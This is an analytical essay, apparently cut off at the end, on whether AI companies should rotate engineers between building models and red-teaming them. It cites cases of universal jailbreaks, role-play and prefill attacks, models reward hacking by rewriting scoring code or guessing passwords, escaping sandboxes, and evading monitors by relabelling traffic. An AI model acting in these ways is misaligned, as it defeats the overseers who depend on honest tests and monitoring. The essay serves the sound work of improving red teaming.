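# Rotating staff between building and attacking AI systems: costs and benefits

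## What rotation means and how a red team's work is judged

A red team is a group of people who attack a system to find its failures before others do. Cancian (2017) explains in *Red Team*, a review of the book of the same title, that the name comes from military maps and exercises, where friendly forces appear in blue and the enemy in red. The book (Zenko, 2015) traces the practice further back, to the Devil's Advocate, the Vatican official who had to argue against candidates for sainthood. Soldiers and computer security teams have long used red teams, and AI companies borrowed the idea from them.

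For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and watched three public testing events. They found that most red teaming of generative AI follows the same steps. An organiser gathers some critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to make it misbehave, and then studies the results to fix the misbehaviour and test later models. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, usually the work of a dedicated team and often done "in collaboration with developers of AI". This definition puts attackers in an awkward position, because they usually form a separate team but often work with the developers whose system they attack.

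Builders train, engineer or ship the system. Rotation is a planned, temporary move of staff between building and attacking. It could improve or damage the search for failures, and there are serious arguments on both sides.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a good example of red-team work. (A system card is a company's document on a model's tests and remaining risks.) The attackers looked for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and a universal one works on many forbidden requests without a redesign for each. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches, then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the ordinary model, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability.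 With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. That fell to 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

That zero is the result for one attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same safeguards and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones it heard about, and the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

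Software now does much of the attacking. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes a system that sends a prompt to a target model, reads the response and tries again, dropping attacks that fail and pursuing those that work. People still have to decide what to search for and how bad a result is, and those are the decisions rotation would affect.

### Rotation and its alternatives

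Talk about rotation tends to run together five different ways of staffing the attack.

Only a timed tour is rotation in the strict sense. An engineer leaves the building team, spends a fixed period (six months, say) in the red team, and then goes back, or a red teamer does the same among the builders. The engineer brings fresh knowledge of how the system came to be the way it is, and also knows from the first day that the people whose work is under attack will soon be colleagues again.

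Someone who transfers permanently brings the same knowledge but has no return date. Their knowledge becomes outdated as the system changes, and they have less reason to stay on good terms with their old team, though they keep their friendships and habits of thought. Comparing tours with transfers would be very useful because the main difference between them is whether the person expects to go back.

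Some companies might instead seat red teamers among the builders without changing anyone's job. The red teamers go to the builders' meetings and hear about design choices as they happen. Daily contact spreads knowledge, and it can also build sympathy between the two groups. Knowing how a model was built may also narrow the red teamers' search for flaws. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it. One of them, a university researcher, said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs related to that training, and become less creative.

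One person can also do both jobs at once. Three of the 17 interviewees were engineers who doubled as red teamers. The roles overlapped for others too. One safety researcher described a working day that included designing attacks, carrying them out and writing up suggested fixes. The person building a system knows it best, but may be looking for faults in their own work. Combining the jobs does not always prevent conflict. An engineer who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and makeup mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

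Finally, a company can hire outside testers. Four private firms attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI mitigated everything they found before launch. OpenAI prefers to use the same firms for each launch so that they get to know its systems. It also shares some inside knowledge with outsiders. OpenAI says it gave the UK institute prototypes of safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Sharing files and access in this way partly substitutes for rotation, but outsiders still don't learn what staff know but haven't written down.

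It is hard to tell from the published results how much gets left behind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's own searches, which had privileged access to the model's reasoning and to the safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks. Four outside firms with narrower access found none that met the severity criteria. This does not show that insiders are better at finding jailbreaks, because the two groups had different access and the outsiders' results had to pass a severity test that OpenAI does not say it applied to its own. The results for GPT-5.6 also point away from an insider advantage, because an outside body with deep access kept breaking the safeguards.

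An outside contract doesn't guarantee independence either. One outsourced tester told Ren and colleagues that, on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the defenders should win because that would save a lot of trouble later.

Companies mix these arrangements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company runs most evaluations in-house, considers outside evaluators' input when deciding whether to launch, and uses crowd workers for adversarial testing, among other tasks.

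### Failure discovery as a chain

Counting jailbreaks is a poor way to judge a red team. If someone finds a flaw and plays it down, or a manager files the report and forgets it, the flaw stays in the product. Failure discovery therefore means the whole chain of finding a flaw, reporting it at its true severity and getting it acted on. For any one flaw, the chance of getting to the end of the chain is

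P = F × R × A

where F is the chance that the red team finds the flaw, R is the chance that the team reports it at its true severity once it has found it, and A is the chance that the company acts on it once it has that report. Each chance assumes that the step before it succeeded, so the multiplication holds even if the three influence one another.

F depends heavily on where people look. One expert interviewed by Ren and colleagues helped test a government chatbot. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce them. A tester who works this way has almost no chance of finding a flaw unrelated to the list.

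R depends on judgment because somebody has to rate severity. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. That may well be right, but Anthropic also made the model. It therefore matters who is in the testers' reporting line, the chain of managers who receive their findings and decide their pay and promotion. One possible protection is to have a second team review the work. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter thezvi reports that one Anthropic team evaluated that model for specific capabilities and another criticised the work before it went to the officer responsible for the company's scaling policy, with the chief executive making the final decision.

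Red teaming can fail even when everyone has done the first two jobs well. Cancian recalls that the US Federal Aviation Administration's red team warned of critical security shortcomings before the attacks of September 11, 2001, but leaders did not act. In a smaller case from the Chinese interviews, testers of a weather-prediction system got into its back end and paused the sensors linked to the AI. Their leaders were furious and ordered them to stop. The testers switched off the features that the attack needed, and the defenders could not repair the underlying weakness. Such failures are more likely when testing starts late. Ren and colleagues found that red teaming often began after the software was complete, sometimes just before release, when repairs cost the most.

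Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has 100 serious flaws and a permanent red team with F = 0.5, R = 0.9 and A = 0.8. The team finds 50 flaws, reports 45 of them at full severity, and the company acts on 36. The company then brings in builders on tours. They are better at finding flaws, so F rises to 0.6, but they are gentler in their reports, so R falls to 0.75. The enlarged team finds 60 flaws, reports 45 at full severity, and the company again acts on 36:

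0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.36

The testers find one fifth more flaws, but their candour falls by one sixth, which cancels the gain. Management would have trouble noticing, because 45 serious reports arrive in both cases. But the testers now know of 15 flaws that they have played down or kept quiet about, up from 5. If the builders also took their colleagues' reports more seriously, and A rose to 0.9, the chance for each flaw would rise to 0.405 and the tours would be worth having. By this measure, rotation is worthwhile when the three proportional changes multiply to more than one.

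The arithmetic may make rotation look better than it is, because it treats all flaws as equally serious and equally likely to be reported honestly. A tester who wants to stay on good terms with the builders has much more reason to play down a flaw that would delay a launch than a trivial bug. The losses in R would then fall mostly on the most serious flaws.

Outsiders can see only part of the chain from published figures. The fullest set comes from July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and uses other software on a person's behalf. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous biological help from it. They made 179 submissions, 110 they thought unsafe and 69 they thought safe but worth a second look. Sixteen submissions scored above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before release, OpenAI either patched each of the 16 or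 decided on review that the content was allowed.

On that account A looks close to perfect. But OpenAI does not say how many findings led to patches and how many to rulings that the content was allowed, and the company decides how serious a finding is when it makes such a ruling. F cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. Other testers found additional ones. The research group FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of work, and the UK institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds, all of which OpenAI patched. The number of flaws that no tester found can be estimated, but only with more detail than these totals give.

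### The dispute and the missing study

Zenko wants red teams to be "Outside and Objective, While Inside and Aware", but it is hard to staff a team that is both. Supporters of rotation say it raises F and A, because builders bring tacit knowledge (know-how that people gain from doing the work and cannot fully write down) and because other builders listen to them. Opponents say it lowers R, because people who will return to the builders are open to capture, the loss of adversarial judgment that happens when attackers come to share the builders' interests or assumptions.

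Nobody seems to have published a measurement that would settle this for AI companies. Two limited searches found no public study of rotation inside one, though such a study may exist. The closest evidence is a set of 17 interviews by Ren and colleagues, and it is only loosely related. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience of red teaming, five were university researchers, and Ren's team found them through social networks and personal referrals. The interviews are good evidence that bosses sometimes pressure testers, but they cannot show whether a tester on a six-month tour gives in more often than a permanent one.

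A proper study would need a record of each tester's jobs immediately before and after the red team, the severity the tester gave each finding, a second rating from somebody with no stake in the launch, and what the company then did. AI companies probably hold most of this data already. Until one of them publishes it, the evidence must come from other fields: programming contests in which teams build software and then break each other's, hired hackers, company auditors who expect to become managers, and army units that play the enemy. Each is relevant to only part of the question, and none involves an AI company.

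## The case for moving builders into the red team

Supporters of rotation want the red team to have the builders' tacit knowledge. The concept of tacit knowledge comes from philosophy, and a sociologist has studied what happens when people try to work without it.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was riding a bicycle. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, and some ride well with a completely wrong theory of it. His best-known wording of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell", is from *The Tacit Dimension*.

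His examples of recognition are closer to what a red team does. People know a familiar face at once but cannot list the features that set it apart. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film that showed him walking. Medical students learn symptoms from textbooks but must practise at the bedside before they can diagnose anyone. A builder who watches a model misbehave may recognise the fault in the same way.

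Polanyi accepted that people can put some of this knowledge into words. An observer can list the separate movements that make up a skill, and the list may help a learner. But the list is always incomplete, and the learner still has to discover how to combine the movements.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) describes how this problem slowed down a group of physicists. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He later interviewed the North American laboratories they had learned from. Anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days. But several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. Two people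 described failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

Rivalry explains part of this. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The bigger problem was that the successful laboratories didn't know which details mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and a laboratory that tried to meet that standard could not make them. Meanwhile a British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Conversely, a scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised that another group's laser depended on a property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. He said only previous experience had let him see it.

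This study offers considerable support for rotation, but it doesn't prove that people have to change jobs. Only four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins traced involved a long stay. Visits and telephone calls were enough for the other eight. The physicists he studied were also trying to copy a laser, whereas a red team tries to break a model and may need to know much less. Programming contests provide more direct evidence of how much an attacker needs to know.

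### What a builder of an AI model may know

A builder may know which training data was left out of early versions of a model. While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model obeyed harmful system prompts, which are instructions a developer sets for a conversation. Given a system prompt that made it a shopping assistant for the dark web, the model tried to find a seller of weapons-grade nuclear material. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the tests, said a colleague in finetuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) then pointed out on Slack that the team seemed to have forgotten some data prepared for this problem. Bowman attributed the mistake at least partly to a typo in a configuration file.

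The missing data was only one of the causes, and Anthropic needed several kinds of repair. Afterwards the model very rarely complied. When it did, the tester had usually combined a harmful system prompt with a long "prefill", an opening the tester writes for the model's reply. A builder who knew about the late repair would start with that combination, using harmful roles unlike those in the added data.

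This is the best public example of builder knowledge in use, and it fits Polanyi's account of diagnosis because somebody saw a symptom and recognised the cause. But the testers had found the symptom before anyone remembered the data. Apollo Research, an outside firm, tested an early version without the repairs and advised against releasing it. Anthropic thinks the same weakness explains most of what Apollo saw. The builder's knowledge therefore helped explain the flaw but not find it, and the builder shared it in a Slack message without changing jobs.

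A second mistake with the same model is a better argument for using builders to find flaws. About 150,000 transcripts from an Anthropic experiment had got into the model's early training data. The experiment used a fictional story about a misbehaving AI, but the transcripts lacked the instructions that explained the fiction. The model sometimes answered as if the story were true, and mentioned a chicken company that the researchers had made up. This happened mostly when a prompt reused the experiment's unusual formatting or asked about animal welfare. The repair removed most of this behaviour. The transcripts were public, so anyone could have tried that formatting, but only someone who knew they were in the training data had a good reason to.

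Builders may also know which rewards a model learned to exploit. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, but it can learn to get the reward without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some of the computer-use tasks on which it trained Claude Mythos 5.1 had accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials. Related behaviour then appeared in tasks outside the training set. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs, but the released model had already practised on them. A builder on the red team who knew about those tasks could easily test for the behaviour by giving the model a job that leads to a login page, withholding the password, and seeing whether it asks for one or starts guessing.

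OpenAI found that during some of the training meant to make o3 and its newer models more capable, the models increasingly reasoned about how a task was graded, rewarded or overseen. A builder who had watched that happen would run the same attack twice, once with hints that someone was grading the result and once without.

Outsiders can find reward hacking too. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran on o3 before its release. The model hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks. In another example, instead of solving a programming problem, o3 replaced the scoring code with a version that always gave full marks. NIST, the US standards agency, now warns evaluators to think about such loopholes because models may have learned to exploit them in training. The general danger is therefore common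 knowledge, but a builder can point out the particular loophole.

Knowing which tests a model practised on is also useful because a pass means less if the model has already seen the questions. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles. It later corrected the system card to say that the training data had mixed puzzles from the public training and test sets. It also replaced the model's charted scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set that it had not trained on. A tester who trusted the first version and took puzzles from the public test set could have chosen ones the model had already practised, while someone who knew what was in the training data would write new ones. The same problem affects safety tests. After the accident with the transcripts, Anthropic could no longer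 rely on tests related to that experiment for Opus 4.

People who build tests also know what those tests cover poorly. Anthropic acknowledged that its automated audit of Mythos 5.1 had relatively little coverage of several agents working together or of very long tasks, so an attacker should try a long task shared among several agents. The company gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal Slack channels and asked it to check a draft of the assessment. The model reported that the list of blind spots left out some that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that the main internal discussion had been about behaviours too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise.

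Finally, builders know which faults the company has decided to tolerate for now. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that some of Claude Fable 5's responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had got worse. It dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service, and was working on a training fix for future models. A red teamer who knew this would ask the same questions somewhere without that system prompt, such as an outside developer's app.

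These examples are public because a company wrote them down. They show that inside knowledge can suggest good attacks, but not how much knowledge stays unwritten. For example, an engineer's suspicion that a fix was rushed and will not hold never appears in a system card.

Builders don't always understand their own models, so a builder who rotates into the red team can't always tell it where to look for problems. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, increasingly put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The habit grew over several generations, and OpenAI had to investigate before it could trace the cause to its training incentives. Anthropic had a more serious problem when Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity test, disregarding evidence that they were real. The company searched the model's training for the source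 of this biased reasoning but did not find a single root cause.

### What builders take back with them

Supporters of rotation expect the builders to benefit as well. An engineer who has spent months getting round safeguards knows which ones failed easily, and can design the next set with those attacks in mind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. Staff then used those failures to design new tests, better training and closer monitoring. OpenAI doesn't present this work as rotation, but a builder with experience of attacking models would be well suited to it.

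The clearest account of rotation itself comes from computer security, where defenders are called the blue team. In Code42's *Red Team + Blue Team = Purple Team*, the software company's security staff describe their own programme. Every two to four weeks, an analyst who normally responds to security alerts helps the attackers develop an exercise. The analyst keeps some ordinary duties, and each rotation ends with a meeting where the team agrees what to fix. The attackers also take turns at defence by reviewing alerts and responses, which the company expects will help them design more targeted attacks.

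Code42 says joint exercises have already improved detection and response times, but it gives no figures and describes the benefits of the rotation mainly as hopes. Its analysts watch a network for intruders, so their closest counterparts at an AI company are the people who monitor models for misuse, not builders in the sense used here. The account is more useful as a description of how short tours can work, including what goes wrong. Constant changes of task can cause burnout. Some engineers also did not want a turn at answering alerts, which made hiring harder.

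Working together should also help the two groups understand each other. A red teamer may report that a role-play gets past the safeguards, while the builder needs to know which kind of training example is missing. A builder who has spent time on the red team can describe the problem both ways. A book on managing red teams, published by Packt, calls an internal team's position its "homefield advantage" and recommends that attackers and defenders work together to get fixes in place quickly.

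A small red team has few senior roles, so an engineer may hesitate to leave a promising job to join one. A tour with a guaranteed return removes much of the career risk, and a red teamer who can move into building has somewhere to go next. A former security chief who has led both kinds of team argues on the website of ISACA, a professional association, that staff should be able to move between attack and defence "without salary sacrifice". The writer also wants companies to open attack training to defenders, and QA, a training company with an interest in that advice, sponsored the post. The point about pay is still sound, because few people will volunteer for a tour that costs them money.

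### Could documents or access do the same job?

Much of the knowledge listed above would fit on a few pages, and a company could share it without anyone having to change jobs. It could keep a record of late data, faulty rewards, contaminated tests and postponed repairs for the red team. It could also give the red team full access to the model and let them question builders freely.

After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic agreed to an investigation by METR. For an initial eight weeks, METR gets wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The Slack exercise with Mythos 5 suggests that software can also search a company's internal discussions for problems that a report leaves out. Outsiders can sometimes find problems without builders' help. The outside partner that caught Mythos 5.1 reading files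 beyond its sandbox later found that the previous generation had used the same exploit, which Anthropic's own tests had missed.

A later case shows that written documents can be insufficient. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals vibrate for an exceptionally long time once set ringing. They measured a "quality factor" of up to 400 million, and nobody in the West could come close. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a Glasgow group finally did. Members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but neither visit produced a high measurement. The Russian returned in the summer of 1999, and they obtained one after another week of work.

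Collins distinguished five kinds of knowledge that people pass on through contact like this. The definitions below are his, and the examples from an AI company are hypothetical.

| Kind of knowledge | Meaning | Possible example | How to share it without a tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Experts keep it to themselves or have no room to print it | A fault that managers have postponed | A written record and permission to speak freely |
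| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't think to mention it, and the learner doesn't know to ask | A dataset that arrived late and got little checking | Interviews may miss it; a few days side by side should help |
| Ostensive | People can show it but not describe it | What a suspicious training run looks like | A demonstration |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something without realising that it matters | Wording test prompts in a way that happens to avoid a fault | Longer joint work |
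| Uncognised | People can do it without knowing how, as with the grammar of their native language | A feel for when a model's answer is slightly wrong | Nothing quick; it takes an apprenticeship |

Documents and interviews work well for the top row and less well for each row below it. But the sapphire work took about three weeks of contact, and no one changed jobs for it. On this evidence, a company should start by keeping the record, then have builders and attackers work side by side for a few days at a time, and use tours for whatever is still missing.

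A tour also brings in only one builder, who knows only part of the system, while a good written record can draw on everyone. For example, the colleague who noticed the missing data for Opus 4 worked on finetuning and would not necessarily have known about the stray transcripts in the early training data.

Supporters reasonably reply that attackers make too many small decisions to consult a builder about each one. Bowman wrote that researchers had to come up with a couple of hundred behaviours and scenarios to explore in the automated tests of Opus 4, and that this was still hard to automate in 2025. A builder on the red team can suggest things that no one thought to ask about. A temporary posting there also teaches the builder to attack, which answering the red team's questions does not.

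Close contact builds trust as well as passing on knowledge. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were right, although they had not seen any high measurements. They stayed convinced through months of failure, even when their Russian colleague admitted that a crystal he had left them was worse than he had said. Collins shows that their confidence was eventually justified. Trust this strong will make builders take a red teamer's warnings seriously, but it may also lead the red teamer to stop checking what the builders say.

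## The case for keeping the red team separate

Opponents of rotation would keep a permanent red team whose members neither come from the building teams nor expect to join them, so that attackers don't trust the builders too much.

In The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*, an interview about the 2015 book *Red Team*, Micah Zenko said that a red team must be independent enough to avoid becoming "institutionally captured", and that the balance is delicate. Independence matters because, as Zenko told companies that hoped to manage without a red team, you "can't grade your own homework". Technical staff have blind spots that they cannot find by themselves.

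Zenko advises that a red team should be independent but also know the organisation from inside. Fowler, in *Book Review*, lists six best practices from Zenko's book, and two of them concern management: the boss must support the team, and must be willing to hear bad news and act on it. A company could fail on both even if its red team is independent.

Zenko also doubted in the interview that everyone can do the job. He said that some excellent programmers and network administrators have no sense of how to act maliciously, and that many people cannot conceive of harming their colleagues. If he is right, a company can't turn a good engineer into a good attacker just by moving the engineer to another team.

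Zenko's later advice on this point is more favourable to rotation. In *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, Zenko (2025) writes that leaders can train nearly anyone to be a proficient red teamer. The article is about teams that question business strategy and explicitly not about hackers, so it doesn't withdraw the earlier doubt. It also doesn't repeat the warning about independence. But Zenko still thinks honest self-assessment is nearly impossible inside most organisations, because clever advocates game the reviews and vocal leaders make clear which answer they want.

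### Five routes to capture

Capture can happen in at least five ways, and honesty protects against only some of them. They damage different steps in dealing with a flaw: finding it (F), reporting it at its true severity (R) and getting it acted on (A).

A builder who joins the red team may have to test their own past work. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws found. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so anyone could hide an agent's traffic from the monitors by changing a single setting to relabel it. An engineer who had written the labelling rule would probably have gone on trusting the label. This mainly damages F, and honesty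 doesn't help, because nobody can report a flaw they haven't thought of. Testing one's own work may also damage R, since a severe rating would embarrass the person giving it.

Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit the same model. For individuals, a company can impose a cooling-off period during which people may not test work they helped to build. But the knowledge that made them useful to the red team goes out of date in the meantime.

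Loyalty to former colleagues can weaken a tester's reporting. Suppose a tester discovers that a simple role-play gets past a filter that a friend spent six months building. The tester could report a severe flaw, or could call it an odd edge case and mention it to the friend over lunch. The friend might fix it faster that way, but the people who decide on the launch would never hear of it, and nobody would check the repair. Loyalty affects reporting most, but the tester may also find fewer flaws if they can't bring themselves to attack a friend's work in earnest. Even honest testers would do some of this, because people sincerely give their friends the benefit of the doubt.

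The hope of a future job is a more direct incentive. Two weeks before the end of a red-team tour, an engineer might find a serious weakness in a safeguard built by the team he or she is about to rejoin, whose manager will soon decide the engineer's pay. Even without a planned return, staff tend to keep quiet. Zenko reports in *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, which is mostly about strategy teams, that almost no employee will criticise internal processes in front of the boss.

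This route damages R. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators should wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed, and they cite similar rules in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing. Rotation guarantees the move that these rules delay. Honest staff would not soften their work deliberately, but they might still do so unconsciously. Experiments on company auditors who expect promotion test this route more directly.

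Attackers may also share the builders' assumptions about what counts as a failure. In July 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research began investigating an incident in which OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later had a reward-seeking model, known as Hacker-Opus, that was strongly inclined to join a simulation of that attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect the model's severe misalignment. The miss illustrates the danger of relying on tests that reflect one group's idea of misalignment, though nobody has shown that shared assumptions caused it.

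Assumptions can also rule out whole areas of testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) criticizes plans for independent testing for concentrating on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglecting everyday harms. For example, a company might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening might need an independent evaluation. A red team that thinks of failure as help with weapons or hacking may never check how the model ranks applicants, or may file unfair rankings as a quality problem if it finds them. Such assumptions reduce both F and R, even when the team is perfectly honest.

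Sympathy for the release date can lead testers to stop searching when time runs short or to rate a flaw as something to fix after launch, and it can lead managers to launch despite a frank report. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people described internal debates about unreleased models. Researchers and other employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This is evidence that staff worry about commercial pressure, but not that testers give in to it, since these employees plainly had limited sympathy for the release date.

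The companies dispute the charge. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and Anthropic's said that the company may hold back even when that is costly. OpenAI has stopped a launch before, according to the title of Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Still, an honest tester can believe that a delay would do more harm than the flaw, so this route would remain even if everyone were honest.

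### How easily experts take a side

The argument against rotation is much stronger if professionals who try to be fair still lean towards one side. The best evidence for this is a study of court experts. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders. They deceived some into thinking they worked for the prosecution and others into thinking they worked for the defence.

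Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the deception worked. The researchers offered free training in two common tests, one for psychopathy and a more standardised one for predicting reoffending. Of the 118 experts who signed up, 108 came back three weeks later to score real case files for $100 each. Before scoring, they spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent one side. Everyone scored the same three main files, and some scored a fourth, about an offender with very low psychopathy. Only four of the 108 guessed that the case was invented.

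In all three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave psychopathy scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The effect was weaker on the standardised test, but in the same direction.

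The researchers expressed the size of the bias as

d = (average prosecution score − average defence score) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much scores vary within a group. The largest d was 0.85. If scores on both sides follow bell curves of equal width, a prosecution expert picked at random would then score the offender higher than a defence expert about 73% of the time. Without bias it would be 50%.

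Murrie's team ruled out self-selection by assigning the sides at random. In real cases, experts choose their clients and lawyers choose their experts. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. Nine per cent would reject work from the prosecution but accept it from the defence, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly on average than colleagues who would work for anyone.

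The bias therefore came from the assignment, but the assignment involved more than being told which side to work for. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the lawyers also made slightly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work. The hint makes the experiment more relevant to tours, because a builder visiting the red team also expects to work for the building team again. However, nobody can tell how much of the bias the hint caused.

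The experts don't seem to have been dishonest. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie says that most people in the field try to be objective and that not every participant showed bias. Even after receiving their scores for comparison, participants generally thought that other kinds of expert were the ones vulnerable to bias. Older experts blamed younger ones, for instance, and newcomers blamed experienced ones. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a "blind spot". A company would therefore learn little by asking its red teamers whether they feel biased.

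Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students to the defence, the prosecution or the court, and asked them to assess a statement in a child abuse case. Their final ratings of its credibility did not differ significantly by side, but participants working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement more than those working for the prosecution. A structured method of comparing hypotheses made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier groups of researchers who tried to create the bias with letters from opposing lawyers. Only one group succeeded. A letter is a weaker influence than a meeting, a fee and the prospect of more work, so the bias may depend on how strongly people feel attached to a side.

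Supporters of rotation can also cite Murrie's result. If a fee and a 15-minute briefing can make an expert lean towards a new side, a builder who joins the red team may soon lean towards the attackers. But the forensic experts had no history with either side and weren't due to switch, so the experiment doesn't show whether a visiting builder would favour their old team or their new one. The result still gives companies a reason to write strict criteria for severity, because the bias was larger on the test that left more to judgment.

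### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Even a frank report has to persuade somebody. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied how groups react to people who disagree, and describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In one experiment, participants sat in groups of four and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured a low sum. The researchers wrote the messages that each participant thought came from the others. Some participants saw no disagreement. Others read arguments for a high sum, attributed either to someone who sincerely held that view or to someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to produce more thoughts of their own and to consider both sides, while the devil's advocate led them to think of more reasons for their original view.

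*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether devil's advocates fail because nobody knows what they really think. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned arguments, and one known to agree with them. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed solutions. The dissenter's comments came from the same script every time. Only sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. Even an advocate who agreed with the arguments had no such effect when the experimenter had assigned the role. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can argue with a person who is pretending.

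Separating the red team makes its criticism more credible only if builders see its members as real dissenters. An opponent of rotation could say that a builder on a red-team tour looks like a devil's advocate, because colleagues know that the builder was defending the system last month and will be defending it again next year. But the company has also appointed its permanent red teamers to object, and in the 2001 experiment, an appointed critic's sincere belief did not make up for having been appointed. Nemeth lists red teaming itself among the role-playing techniques that often lack authenticity. These experiments therefore suggest that builders may discount criticism from either kind of red team.

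After abolishing the traditional Devil's Advocate in the early 1980s, the Vatican invited a sincere critic to argue against making Mother Teresa a saint. He was the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant, although Nemeth suspects that it led to better scrutiny of the evidence.

Unlike Nemeth's dissenters, red teamers can often prove their case. If a jailbreak works, the builders can run it themselves, so the attacker's sincerity hardly matters. Sincerity matters more in disagreements that no demonstration can settle, such as whether a rare failure is bad enough to delay a launch.

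### How a separate team can fail

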